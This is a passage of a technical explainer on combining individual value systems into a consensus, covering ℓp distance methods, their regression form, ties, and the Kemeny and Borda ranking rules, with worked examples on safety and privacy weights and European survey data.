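# Combining individual value systems into a consensus value system

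## Value systems and the problem of combining them

A value system describes what a person cares about. It consists of a set of values, such as safety, privacy or fairness, the person's view of how far each available action promotes or harms each value, and which values matter more to the person. Combining, or aggregating, value systems means computing a single one that can represent a whole group. Most work on the problem comes from artificial intelligence researchers who study multiagent systems, in which many people or programs act alongside each other under common rules. They take much of their mathematics from social choice theory, the older study of how groups turn individual votes and preferences into collective decisions.

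The result is usually called a consensus value system. "Consensus" here refers only to the output of a calculation, even if nobody in the group has agreed to it.

One reason to combine value systems is to design AI systems that serve people who disagree. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) published the first aggregation method in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, objecting that most earlier work on aligning AI with human values had assumed a single value system. Another reason is to improve public decision-making. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give the example of participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend a fixed sum of public money. The 2023 process in Paris, one of the more successful, drew 137,622 voters, about 6.5% of residents, and such low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens. A value system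 that represented all residents could correct for this bias.

### The four parts

In its most compact definition, a value system is a set of values and a preference relation over them. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) uses this definition and includes a person's judgements of actions in the definition of each value. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) separates a value system into four parts: the values relevant to the context, the available alternatives (actions or policies), the person's judgements of how far each alternative promotes or demotes each value, and the person's preferences among the values. Separating these parts makes it easier to see how people's value systems differ.

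A Dutch consultation illustrates all four. In 2020, residents of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân answered a survey about future energy policy by dividing 100 points among six policy options and giving written reasons. The options were the alternatives, and ranged from the municipality taking the lead to leaving matters to the market. The survey's designers identified the five most common values in the written reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. A table for each resident held the judgements, with a row for every value and a column for every option. Each judgement here was a 1 if the value was relevant to the option for that resident and a 0 if it was not. A ranking of the five values completed the value system.

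Such a table is a judgement matrix. In its more general form, the entries run from −1 to +1, so they can express harm as well as benefit. For the value of respect, someone raised in a Western culture gives wearing black to a funeral a positive score and wearing bright colours a negative one. The 2022 version of the definition had two scores for every action, one for doing it and one for not doing it. At the scene of a road accident, for example, someone might score helping +1 and failing to help −1 for the value of benevolence. Abia and colleagues add a coherence condition that the product of the two scores may not be positive, so nobody can give positive scores to both doing and not doing the same action for the same value.

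The alternatives belong in the definition because people's priorities depend on the situation. Someone may generally put freedom above safety but put safety first during a pandemic.

Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that everyone in the group considers the same values and the same alternatives, so only their judgements and preferences need to be combined. But a person whose main concern is missing from the list of values has no way to register it.

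### Three ways to write down preferences

A ranking is the oldest notation and requires the least from people. In a worked example by Lera-Leri and colleagues, a resident in the Dutch survey gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. Each value's score is the sum of the points given to the options to which it is relevant. Cost-effectiveness scores 100, nature and landscape 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70. Sorting these scores gives the ranking. If the resident's written reasons mention cooperation but never leadership, cooperation ranks above leadership.

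A second notation, the preference matrix, compares values two at a time. The entry in row *j* and column *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the person prefers value *j* to value *k*, with 0.5 meaning indifference. For example, an entry of 0.75 could represent a preference for environmental protection over economic development. If the only entries allowed are 0 and 1, the matrix records which value in each pair is preferred, but not how strongly. Some entries may be blank. Unlike a ranking, the matrix can also contain cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

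Lera-Leri and colleagues took real data in this form on 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey. The Netherlands prefers religiosity to permissiveness with a grade of 0.32, and Georgia with a grade of 0.94. Each grade is the share of respondents who call religion important in their lives. This treats the number of people who hold a preference as the strength of the country's preference, so a nation of mild believers would get the same grade as a nation of fervent ones.

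The last notation gives each value a weight, a non-negative number that says how much the value counts, with all of a person's weights summing to one. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, illustrate it with four friends who must choose between a private car and car sharing in the light of power, tradition and safety. One of them has the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 7 he scores the private car 6, 3 and 3 by the three values, and car sharing 2, 5 and 5: sharing takes away his say over where to go, but he is used to it and does not think he drives well. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives

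- private car: 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6
- car sharing: 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4

and so he should share.

This weighted sum is a common way to get from values to choices. For instance, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it can represent every person's value system. This is a substantial assumption because under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one value always makes up for a loss on another. A weighted sum therefore cannot represent a person who would not sacrifice a particular value for any gain on the others.

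The notations also carry different amounts of information. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 on two values yield the same ranking as weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so no one can recover the weights from the ranking. Someone who has collected only rankings therefore cannot use a method that needs weights.

### From behaviour to a consensus

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) defines value inference as the whole process of deriving a group's value system from people's behaviour, and divides it into three steps.

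The first step is identification, which determines which values are relevant to the decision. Psychologists have drawn up general lists of human values, but these are too generic for most practical purposes. The next step is estimation, which works out each person's value system. When asked directly about their values, people tend to give hypothetical answers that do not match what they do, so Liscio and colleagues prefer to infer values from people's choices and the reasons they give for them. Aggregation then combines the individual value systems into one.

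Formally, let VS be the set of all possible value systems and let the group have *n* members. An aggregation function is a mapping

F : VSⁿ → VS

which takes *n* value systems, one from each member, and returns one value system of the same kind. That is a very permissive definition. A function that always returns the first member's value system and ignores everybody else's satisfies it perfectly well. The disagreements in this field are about what more to ask of F, and in some cases about whether a single output is the right thing to want.

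Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the consensus value system. Liscio and colleagues imagine a stakeholder, Amber, whose estimated value system is far from the group's. The list of values may omit something that matters to her, her behaviour may have been misinterpreted, or she may dispute that she differs from the group at all. A better aggregation function helps only in the last case, where the aggregation itself needs to be re-examined.

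### The same word, opposite judgements

An ordinary voting rule is not enough to combine people's value systems, because two people can rank the same value first and mean different things by it. In an example from Abia and colleagues, one person thinks widespread gun ownership promotes security because it lets people defend themselves, while another thinks strict gun control promotes it because it reduces gun violence. A vote on values would show that both people rank security first, but it would not help a policymaker choose a gun policy.

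Averaging the judgements as well does not rescue the result. If the two people score gun ownership +0.8 and −0.8 by security, the average is zero, and the consensus has security as its most important value under a reading that neither of them accepts. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting the label into "personal security" and "public security", which turns a dispute about meaning into a dispute about priority. (Whether a method should allow personal judgements at all or impose shared ones is a design choice with costs on both sides.)

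In the European Values Study data, Lera-Leri and colleagues score divorce with respect to religiosity at +0.53 for Denmark and −0.50 for Georgia, which looks like a real case of the gun example. The measure is indirect, though, because it records what citizens who call religion important think of divorce, and a religious Dane may accept divorce for reasons unrelated to religion.

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), the psychologists Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, against 3% of the Indians. But answers varied so much within each country that few large differences between countries emerged. In a second study, 677 Brazilian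 and British students matched concrete examples to the values behind them. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 correctly and the British 110 of 137. The two groups differed sharply on only five examples. One was travelling, which 84% of the Brazilians linked to pleasure, while 75% of the British linked it to freedom.

So people think of different examples of a value but mostly recognise each other's. This difference is milder than the dispute over guns, because using a bin and cutting carbon emissions do not conflict. Turkey is a harder case. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people there value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less, and that support for equality is associated with slightly lower support for gender equality.

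Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the optimistic view that in many domains, including medicine, people nearly agree on what the relevant values mean but differ greatly in how much importance they attach to each. That seems right for a profession with settled terms, or for a narrow decision such as choosing a route. It is a poor assumption for gun policy or divorce, and a group most needs a way to combine its members' views when policies are contested.

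### Norms, and an example with cameras

The word "norm" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, sometimes within one paper. Lera-Leri and colleagues use the mathematical sense, a measure of a vector's length, when they call their calculation a norm approximation problem, but they mean rules of conduct when they write about aligning norms with values. Singh, Arrott and colleagues (2013) describe the usual notion in multiagent research as a standard of correct behaviour, roughly the family that includes commitments, obligations and prohibitions. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) say that values motivate a person from within, whereas norms come from outside, usually from an organisation, through means such as legislation, guidelines and contracts. People can depart from a norm if they can justify doing so. From here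 on, "norm" always means a rule of conduct, and "distance" means the mathematical quantity.

One of the main uses of a value system is choosing norms. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Serramia and others on selecting the set of norms most aligned with a given ordering of values. If the norms are for a group, someone must first produce the group's ordering, and different methods may produce different orderings.

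A small invented case makes the methods easier to compare. Five stakeholders share a building and care about two values, safety and privacy, with these weights:

| Stakeholder | Weight on safety | Weight on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Someone proposes a norm that allows cameras in the shared corridors. On the scale from −1 to +1, all five stakeholders judge it at +0.6 for safety and −0.4 for privacy. By design, they agree on what safety and privacy mean, unlike in the case of guns and security, so they differ only in their weights. Each person's two weights sum to one, so the weight on safety also determines the weight on privacy.

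Researchers have proposed five ways to turn such data into something the group can use. Lera-Leri and colleagues compute the value system with the smallest ℓp distance from everyone's, where the exponent p sets how much influence the people furthest away have. The Kemeny rule, a standard social choice method that Abia and colleagues name as a candidate, uses only rankings and picks the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the members' own. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose fitting the consensus to decisions, so that it leads to choices as close as possible to those that each person's value system would produce. In deliberation, people revise their views over several rounds, as in the Delphi method, where experts answer successive anonymous questionnaires. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues sort people into groups, each with a value system that all its members can accept, instead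 of seeking a single value system for everyone.

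## One consensus by minimising distance

In the ℓp method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, the exponent p determines which value system counts as closest to everyone's. At p = 1 the method minimises the sum of the gaps between the members and the consensus, and at p = ∞ it minimises the largest gap. Exponents in between give large gaps extra weight but still count small ones.

The best argument for the method is that anyone who averages people's scores is already using it. In the Dutch energy survey, Siebert and colleagues, who developed the technique for estimating the residents' value systems, combined the residents' rankings by taking the mean position of each value. Lera-Leri and colleagues point out that this is the p = 2 consensus. Averaging is therefore one of infinitely many settings rather than a neutral default, and other settings can give other results. Including p in the formula means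 that whoever runs the calculation has to state their choice, and a critic can rerun it with a different p. The literature treats the choice of p as a choice between ethical principles, from utilitarian at p = 1 to egalitarian at p = ∞.

The method is also very general, since one formula covers rankings, preference matrices, value weights and judgement matrices, which are all arrays of numbers. Lera-Leri and colleagues ran it on the rankings of 795 Dutch residents and the graded preferences of the 34 European countries. If someone has left a cell of a preference matrix blank, the corresponding term can drop out of the sum. The method also takes little computation, because p = 2 has an explicit solution and standard algorithms handle the other exponents.

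### From regret to disagreement

The distances go back to Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*. Yu considered a group whose members each have a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each possible decision is for them. Take the highest utility that each member could get from any available decision, and list these figures side by side. Yu called this list the utopia point, and usually no single decision achieves it. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, define a member's regret as the shortfall from that member's best utility. The group regret of an outcome y is then

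Rₚ(y) = [ Σⱼ (y*ⱼ − yⱼ)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where y*ⱼ is the best that member j could get and yⱼ is what j actually gets. The recommended compromise is the outcome with the smallest group regret.

Other researchers turned this into a way of combining opinions. *Distance-based consensus methods* (González-Pachón and Romero, 1999) looks for a ranking that minimises either the total or the largest disagreement with several committees' rankings. *Aggregation of preferences in an environmental economics context* (Linares and Romero, 2002) does the same with weights. Linares and Romero asked regulators, academics, electricity companies and environmentalists in Spain how much weight to give cost, three kinds of emissions and radioactive waste in planning the country's power supply. *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2011) describes its procedure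 as an adaptation of Yu's distances.

Yu's regret measures a loss of utility, but the adapted distance measures only a difference of opinion between a person and the consensus. At p = 1, a person whose judgement lies 0.4 from the consensus counts as twice as badly served as someone 0.2 away, even if the first person hardly cares about the matter. Yu and Leitmann had already warned that compromise solutions compare one person's utility with another's, and that rescaling one person's utility has the same effect as changing that person's weight. Similarly, when judgements are scored from −1 to +1 and p is above 1, someone who habitually uses the ends of the scale can pull the consensus further than someone who holds the same views but scores cautiously.

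### The formula and its two uses

Let Tᵢ be the array of numbers that describes person i, let S be the consensus array, and let h run over the entries. Each person has a social influence weight wᵢ, a multiplier that lets some people count for more than others. The distance is

Uₚ = [ Σᵢ wᵢ Σₕ |Tᵢ[h] − S[h]|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

and the consensus is the S that makes it smallest. At p = ∞ the expression becomes the largest single gap |Tᵢ[h] − S[h]| over all people and all entries.

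Lera-Leri and colleagues minimise this distance twice. The first calculation uses each person's judgement matrix as Tᵢ and produces a consensus judgement matrix. The second uses each person's preferences among the values as Tᵢ and produces the consensus preferences. These two results, together with the shared values and actions, make up the consensus value system. The calculations are independent, so they can use different exponents.

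Because of this separation, the consensus can fail to support a proposal that everyone favours. A person's judgements and preferences lead to a choice only when combined. Suppose that Ana puts 0.9 of her weight on safety and 0.1 on privacy, and judges a proposal at +0.8 for safety and −0.8 for privacy. Ben puts 0.1 on safety and 0.9 on privacy, and judges the proposal at −0.8 for safety and +0.8 for privacy. Each of them gives it a total score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64, so both are firmly in favour. The p = 2 consensus has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and judgements of 0 and 0, so the proposal scores zero under it.

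### Turning the problem into a regression

A regression looks for the unknowns x that bring a product Ax as close as possible to a column of data b. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that both minimisations have this form, which lets them use existing software. The construction takes four steps:

1. Write each person's array as one long column. A judgement matrix with two values and two actions becomes a column of four numbers. Call the length of the column m.
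2. Move the influence weight inside the power. Since wᵢ|gap|ᵖ equals |wᵢ^(1/p) × gap|ᵖ, multiplying every gap of person i by wᵢ^(1/p) has the same effect as weighting it outside.
3. Build A by stacking n identity matrices, one per person, each with m rows and m columns. An identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiply the i-th one by wᵢ^(1/p).
4. Build b by stacking the people's columns in the same order, with the same multipliers.

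An identity matrix leaves x unchanged, so Ax consists of n weighted copies of the candidate consensus, each lined up with one person's column in b. The difference Ax − b therefore contains every weighted gap exactly once, so minimising Uₚ means choosing x to minimise the ℓp distance between Ax and b.

If the five stakeholders in the camera example have equal influence, A has ten rows and two columns. The rows alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and b contains 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and so on, ending with E's 0.9 and 0.1. The two unknowns are the consensus weights on safety and privacy.

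The judgements work the same way. The 2022 study covered 34 countries, two values and two actions, with separate scores for doing and not doing each action, so the regression for the judgements had 272 rows and 8 unknowns. The regression for the preferences had 136 rows and 4 unknowns, because each country's preference matrix has four cells.

### Median, mean and midpoint

Every row of A has only one non-zero number, so each gap involves a single entry of the consensus. For a finite p, the problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each entry, which is to find the x that minimises Σ wᵢ|tᵢ − x|ᵖ, where t₁, …, tₙ are the figures people supply for that entry.

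At p = 1, the consensus is the weighted median, the point where neither side holds more than half of the total influence weight. Moving x slightly to the right increases its distance from everyone on the left and decreases its distance from everyone on the right by the same amount, so the move reduces the total weighted distance only while more influence weight lies to the right than to the left. The five weights on safety are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, so the consensus is C's 0.30. It would still be 0.30 if E's weight on safety were 0.5 instead of 0.9.

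At p = 2, setting the derivative to zero gives Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − x) = 0, and hence

x = Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ

which is the weighted mean. Lera-Leri and colleagues get there through the standard least-squares solution, x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb. With stacked identity matrices, AᵀA is just the identity matrix multiplied by the sum of the influence weights, so the formula reduces to the mean. The weights on safety add up to 1.9, and the consensus is 0.38.

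At p = ∞ only the largest gap counts. For a single entry this is always the gap to the lowest or the highest figure. Moving x towards one of them widens the gap to the other, so the best x is their midpoint, (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.50, whatever the weights of B, C and D.

For exponents between these cases, the two sides have to balance. The sum of wᵢ(x − tᵢ)ᵖ⁻¹ over the people below x must equal the sum of wᵢ(tᵢ − x)ᵖ⁻¹ over the people above it. At p = 3 the gaps enter as squares, so E's large gap can offset four smaller ones:

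(x − 0.1)² + (x − 0.2)² + (x − 0.3)² + (x − 0.4)² = (0.9 − x)²

This simplifies to 3x² − 0.2x − 0.51 = 0, and x is about 0.447.

| Exponent p | Consensus weight on safety | Consensus weight on privacy | Sum of gaps on safety | Largest gap on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.447 | 0.553 | 1.24 | 0.453 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.40 |

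With only two values, the consensus weights here always sum to one, because each person's gap on privacy is equal and opposite to their gap on safety. With three or more, the medians might not sum to one.

### Algorithms

Computers solve the p = 1 and p = ∞ cases by linear programming, a technique for minimising a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. Absolute values do not fit this format, so Linares and Romero split each gap into two non-negative parts. For each person, let uᵢ be the amount by which tᵢ exceeds the consensus and vᵢ the amount by which it falls short, so that

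x + uᵢ − vᵢ = tᵢ

For p = 1, the program minimises the sum of wᵢ(uᵢ + vᵢ). At x = 0.30, A is 0.2 below the consensus and B is 0.1 below, while D is 0.1 above and E is 0.6 above, which gives the total of 1.00 in the table. For p = ∞, the program adds an unknown, M, requires every uᵢ + vᵢ to be at most M, and minimises M.

This last constraint has two versions, which protect different people. *Inferring consensus weights from pairwise comparison matrices without suitable properties* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2007) requires each person's total disagreement, summed over all entries, to stay below M. The formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues limits each entry separately. Suppose one person differs from the consensus by 0.3 on six entries and another by 0.5 on a single entry. The first has the larger total, 1.8 against 0.5, but the second has the larger single gap. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe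 their p = ∞ solution as minimising the disagreement of the most displaced member, which fits the 2007 version better than their own.

Before the regression approach, researchers found intermediate solutions by minimising a mix of the two objectives, (1 − λ)M plus λ times the sum of gaps, with λ between 0 and 1. This keeps the problem linear, but the solution jumps as λ changes. For the weights on safety, the consensus is 0.30 when λ is above 0.5, 0.40 when λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.50 when λ is below 0.25. In the Spanish electricity study, Linares and Romero got the same solution for every λ above 0.33. Varying p instead moves the camera consensus smoothly from 0.30 to 0.50. A follow-up to Yu's paper, *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, proves that Yu's compromise also changes continuously with p under certain conditions.

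For exponents other than 1, 2 and ∞, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares, which is based on the identity |gap|ᵖ = |gap|ᵖ⁻² × gap². If |gap|ᵖ⁻² were a constant, the solution would be a weighted mean. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess, computes the gaps there, and uses |gap|ᵖ⁻² as additional weights to compute a weighted mean, which becomes the next guess.

This procedure can fail in its plain form, as it does in the camera example with p = 3 and a starting guess of 0.5. The gaps are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and the mean with these weights is 0.56/1.4 = 0.4. From 0.4, the gaps are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.5, and the mean is 0.55/1.1 = 0.5. The guesses therefore alternate between 0.4 and 0.5 and never reach 0.447. In this example, moving only half the distance at each step fixes the problem, and the guesses become 0.5, 0.45 and 0.447.

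Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, warn that the technique is not guaranteed to converge for p ≥ 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a modified version, published by Adil, Peng and Sachdeva in 2019, and call it the only approach to ℓp-regression that is certain to converge for every p. That claim is too strong, because the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and Salas-Molina and colleagues solve it for arbitrary p with a general convex optimiser. Without further constraints, the problem is easier still, because each entry is a separate problem in one unknown that a program can solve by repeatedly halving an interval. General solvers are needed when constraints link the entries, for example when the consensus weights must sum to one.

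A convex optimiser can also handle several exponents at once, so each stakeholder can choose one. Salas-Molina and colleagues found that adding the raw distances does not work. In their test case, a forest plan in the Swedish town of Lycksele, the p = 1 distance was 184.17 and the p = ∞ distance was 4, and an equal mix of the two gave exactly the p = 1 consensus. They instead divide each distance by its smallest possible value before adding them.

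### Why influence weights vanish at p = ∞

In the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues, giving someone an influence weight of 3 has the same effect as adding two more people with identical views. Positive weights therefore have no effect at p = ∞, where the consensus is the midpoint between the extremes, because extra copies of a person do not move the extremes. The regression form leads to the same conclusion, because the multiplier wᵢ^(1/p) approaches 1 as p grows, for any positive weight. A weight of 0.1 becomes a multiplier of 0.32 at p = 2, 0.79 at p = 10 and 0.98 at p = 100.

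Suppose E is about to move out of the building, and the others decide to give E a tenth of the weight that each of them has. The mean falls from 0.38 to 0.27, but the midpoint stays at 0.50 and would change only if E's weight were zero. In the European data, Lera-Leri and colleagues likewise got the same p = ∞ consensus whether they weighted countries equally or by population.

Salas-Molina and colleagues avoid this by using wᵢᵖ in place of wᵢ. The weight then multiplies the gap itself, and at p = ∞ the method minimises the largest weighted gap. With E's weight at a tenth, the consensus drops to 0.25, halfway between A and D. E's gap of 0.65 counts as only 0.065, less than the 0.15 of A and D. The drawback is that the weights no longer work as head counts, because at p = 2 a weight of 3 counts as nine people. If the weights stand for populations, the original formula is the right one, and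 the weights disappear at p = ∞ because only the extremes matter there. The alternative makes more sense for weights that express how much someone has at stake, since a small stake should remain small at every p.

### When several answers tie

If p is strictly between 1 and ∞, there is exactly one best consensus. Yu and Leitmann list the same property for Yu's compromise solutions under a convexity condition. At p = 1 and p = ∞, there may be many best consensuses, and the choice between them can matter.

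Ties at p = 1 occur when the group has an even number of equally weighted people, because any value between the two middle values gives the same sum of gaps. In the Spanish study, four regulators gave cost weights of 0.250, 0.667, 0.833 and 0.875, so any consensus weight from 0.667 to 0.833 is optimal. Linares and Romero point out this kind of tie.

When the 34 countries are weighted equally, the two middle grades for preferring religiosity to permissiveness are Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51. Lera-Leri and colleagues report a consensus of 0.504 and conclude that religiosity narrowly comes first. But 0.49 has the same sum of gaps and puts permissiveness first, so at p = 1 the data don't determine which value Europe prefers.

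Ties are even more common at p = ∞, because only the entry with the widest spread of opinion determines the largest gap. In the European data, that entry is the judgement of parenthood by homosexual couples with respect to permissiveness, which runs from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to +0.70 in Iceland. Its consensus must lie near the midpoint, about −0.08, which makes the largest gap about 0.78. Every other entry can take any value that keeps its gaps within that limit. For divorce with respect to religiosity, where countries range from −0.50 to +0.56, any consensus from about −0.21 to +0.27 is optimal, so divorce could count as either harmful or beneficial.

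This explains why the 2022 and 2024 papers report different p = ∞ results from the same survey data. For divorce with respect to permissiveness, the consensus is 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper, and both are optimal. Their results match only for the judgement with the widest spread.

When solutions tie at p = ∞, it is sensible to take the midpoint of every entry, because the solutions for finite p approach it as p grows. For divorce with respect to permissiveness, the midpoint is 0.155, close to the 2024 figure. At p = 1, the usual convention is to take the middle of the tied range. For the 34 countries, that is about 0.495, which puts permissiveness very slightly ahead.

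## Consensus as the closest ranking

The ℓp method computes each entry of the consensus separately, so the entries need not fit together. When the entries are preferences among values, the result may be something nobody could follow. Suppose three people rank safety, privacy and fairness like this:

- safety, privacy, fairness
- privacy, fairness, safety
- fairness, safety, privacy

If each ranking is written as a preference matrix of zeros and ones, the p = 1 consensus is the median of each cell, which is the majority preference. Two of the three people put safety above privacy, two put privacy above fairness, and two put fairness above safety. The consensus matrix therefore contains a cycle, even though no individual's preferences do. The p = 2 consensus has the same cycle, with grades of 2/3 instead of ones.

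A cycle is useless for choosing between norms, because whichever value comes first, two out of three people would prefer another. The usual solution in voting theory is to allow only rankings without cycles and find the one closest to the members' own rankings.

### The Kemeny ranking

"Closest" requires a distance between rankings. The standard one is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. The Kemeny ranking, named after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959, is the ranking S with the smallest total distance

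K(T₁, S) + K(T₂, S) + … + K(Tₙ, S)

where Tᵢ is person i's ranking and K is the Kendall tau distance.

This is the p = 1 problem on matrices of zeros and ones, with the added constraint that S must be a ranking. If a person ranks safety and privacy in the opposite order to S, their matrix and S's differ by 1 in both the cell that compares safety with privacy and the cell that compares privacy with safety. The sum of the differences is therefore twice the Kendall distance, so the same S minimises both.

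Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, splits the total into two parts, which makes it easier to see what the constraint costs. For any two values a and b, let n(a,b) be the number of people who put a above b. Then

total distance = Σ min[n(a,b), n(b,a)] + Σ (margins of the majorities that S overrules)

with both sums running over all pairs of values. Whichever way S orders a pair, at least the minority on that pair will disagree, and the sum of the minorities is the same for every S. Only the overruled majorities make a difference. If the majorities form no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows all of them. If they do form a cycle, it overrules the set of majorities with the smallest combined margin.

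In the three-person cycle every margin is 1, so overruling any one of the majorities gives an equally close ranking. The three resulting rankings are the ones the people submitted, and they tie with a total distance of 4, so the constraint guarantees a ranking but not a unique one.

Kemeny's method is strongly majoritarian. If more than half of the group submit the same ranking, they form the majority on every pair, so their ranking is the Kemeny ranking no matter how the others rank the options.

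### Borda, and what happens at other exponents

Take five people. Three of them rank safety first, privacy second and fairness third. The other two rank privacy first, fairness second and safety third. There are six possible rankings of three values:

| Candidate ranking | Distance from each of the three | Distance from each of the two | Total | Sum of squares | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
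| safety, privacy, fairness | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| privacy, safety, fairness | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| privacy, fairness, safety | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| safety, fairness, privacy | 1 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| fairness, safety, privacy | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| fairness, privacy, safety | 3 | 1 | 11 | 29 | 3 |

The Kemeny ranking is the same as the majority's, with a total distance of 4. Ranking by mean position instead puts privacy first, with a mean of 1.6, ahead of safety at (3 × 1 + 2 × 3)/5 = 1.8 and fairness at 2.6.

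Sorting by mean position gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method in which the last item on a ballot gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. Here privacy gets 7 points, safety 6 and fairness 2. The Dutch energy survey's mean-position ranking was therefore a Borda ranking.

Setting p = 2 also gives the Borda ranking when people's data are positions and the output must be a ranking. Let tᵢ(v) be the position person i gives to value v, and s(v) its position in the consensus. The consensus minimises the sum of [tᵢ(v) − s(v)]² over all people and values. Expanding the square gives tᵢ(v)² − 2tᵢ(v)s(v) + s(v)². The squared terms add up to the same number for every ranking, since every ranking uses each position once. Minimising the total therefore means maximising the sum of tᵢ(v)s(v), which happens when the consensus orders the values by their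 mean position.

With yes/no comparisons, by contrast, every finite exponent p gives the Kemeny ranking if the output must be a ranking. Every gap is then 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a power does not change it. At p = ∞, unless the whole group agrees, the largest gap is 1 for every candidate ranking, so they all tie.

Abia and colleagues avoid this by applying the exponent to each person's whole distance from the consensus rather than to single entries. With the Kendall distance, their formula is Kemeny's rule when p = 1. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) studies p = 2, which minimises the sum of the squared distances. Setting p = ∞ minimises the largest distance. In the example, p = 2 and p = ∞ both give privacy, safety, fairness, which is one swap away from each person's ranking.

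Squared Kemeny and Borda agree here, but they are different rules. If five people hold the first ranking and two hold the other, safety has 10 Borda points to privacy's 9, so Borda puts safety first. The sum of squared distances is 2 × 4 = 8 for safety, privacy, fairness and 5 + 2 = 7 for privacy, safety, fairness, so squared Kemeny still puts privacy first. More generally, when a group is split between these two rankings, the larger camp gets its own ranking as the consensus

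- under Kemeny, if it has more than half of the people
- under Borda, if it has more than two-thirds
- under squared Kemeny, if it has more than three-quarters
- under the largest-distance rule, only if nobody belongs to the other camp.

### The axiomatic case for Kemeny

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings has every property one would want, so an argument for Kemeny has to say which properties matter most. Kemeny himself did not settle the matter. He put forward both the ranking that minimises total distance, which he called the median, and the one that minimises squared distance, which he called the mean, and left the choice between them open. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, argued for the median and proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one with three properties:

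- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers a to b, the consensus never places b directly above a. If the group is evenly split on two neighbours, the ranking with those two exchanged is also a consensus.
- Consistency: if two separate groups reach the same consensus ranking, the merged group reaches it too. If each group has several tied rankings, the merged group keeps exactly those that both had.

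It is easy to check that Kemeny's rule has these properties. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only the comparison between them, so if a ranking places b directly above a against the majority, swapping them reduces its total distance from the individual rankings. Consistency holds because the total distance for the merged group is the sum of the totals for its two parts, so a ranking that minimises both totals also minimises their sum. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other rule has all of these properties.

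Borda is neutral and consistent but lacks the Condorcet property. In the five-person example, safety beats privacy by three to two, yet Borda places privacy directly above safety. This order depends on fairness being on the list. Without fairness, the same five people give safety 3 points and privacy 2, so safety ranks above privacy. A defender of Borda could argue that a sensible rule should reflect the fact that the two dissenters put safety last while nobody puts privacy last, but they put safety last rather than second only because fairness is on the list. This is a serious weakness for value systems, because analysts draw up the list of values and may well split one value into two or leave one out. Kemeny's order of two values can also change when a third is removed, but only if there are cycles or ties.

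The theorem also supports the demand for a full ranking. Young and Levenglick prove that if a rule names only a winner, it cannot respect majorities and be consistent at once, provided there are at least three alternatives. Kemeny's rule escapes because its consistency applies to whole rankings. The escape has a price, which a case with 15 people brings out:

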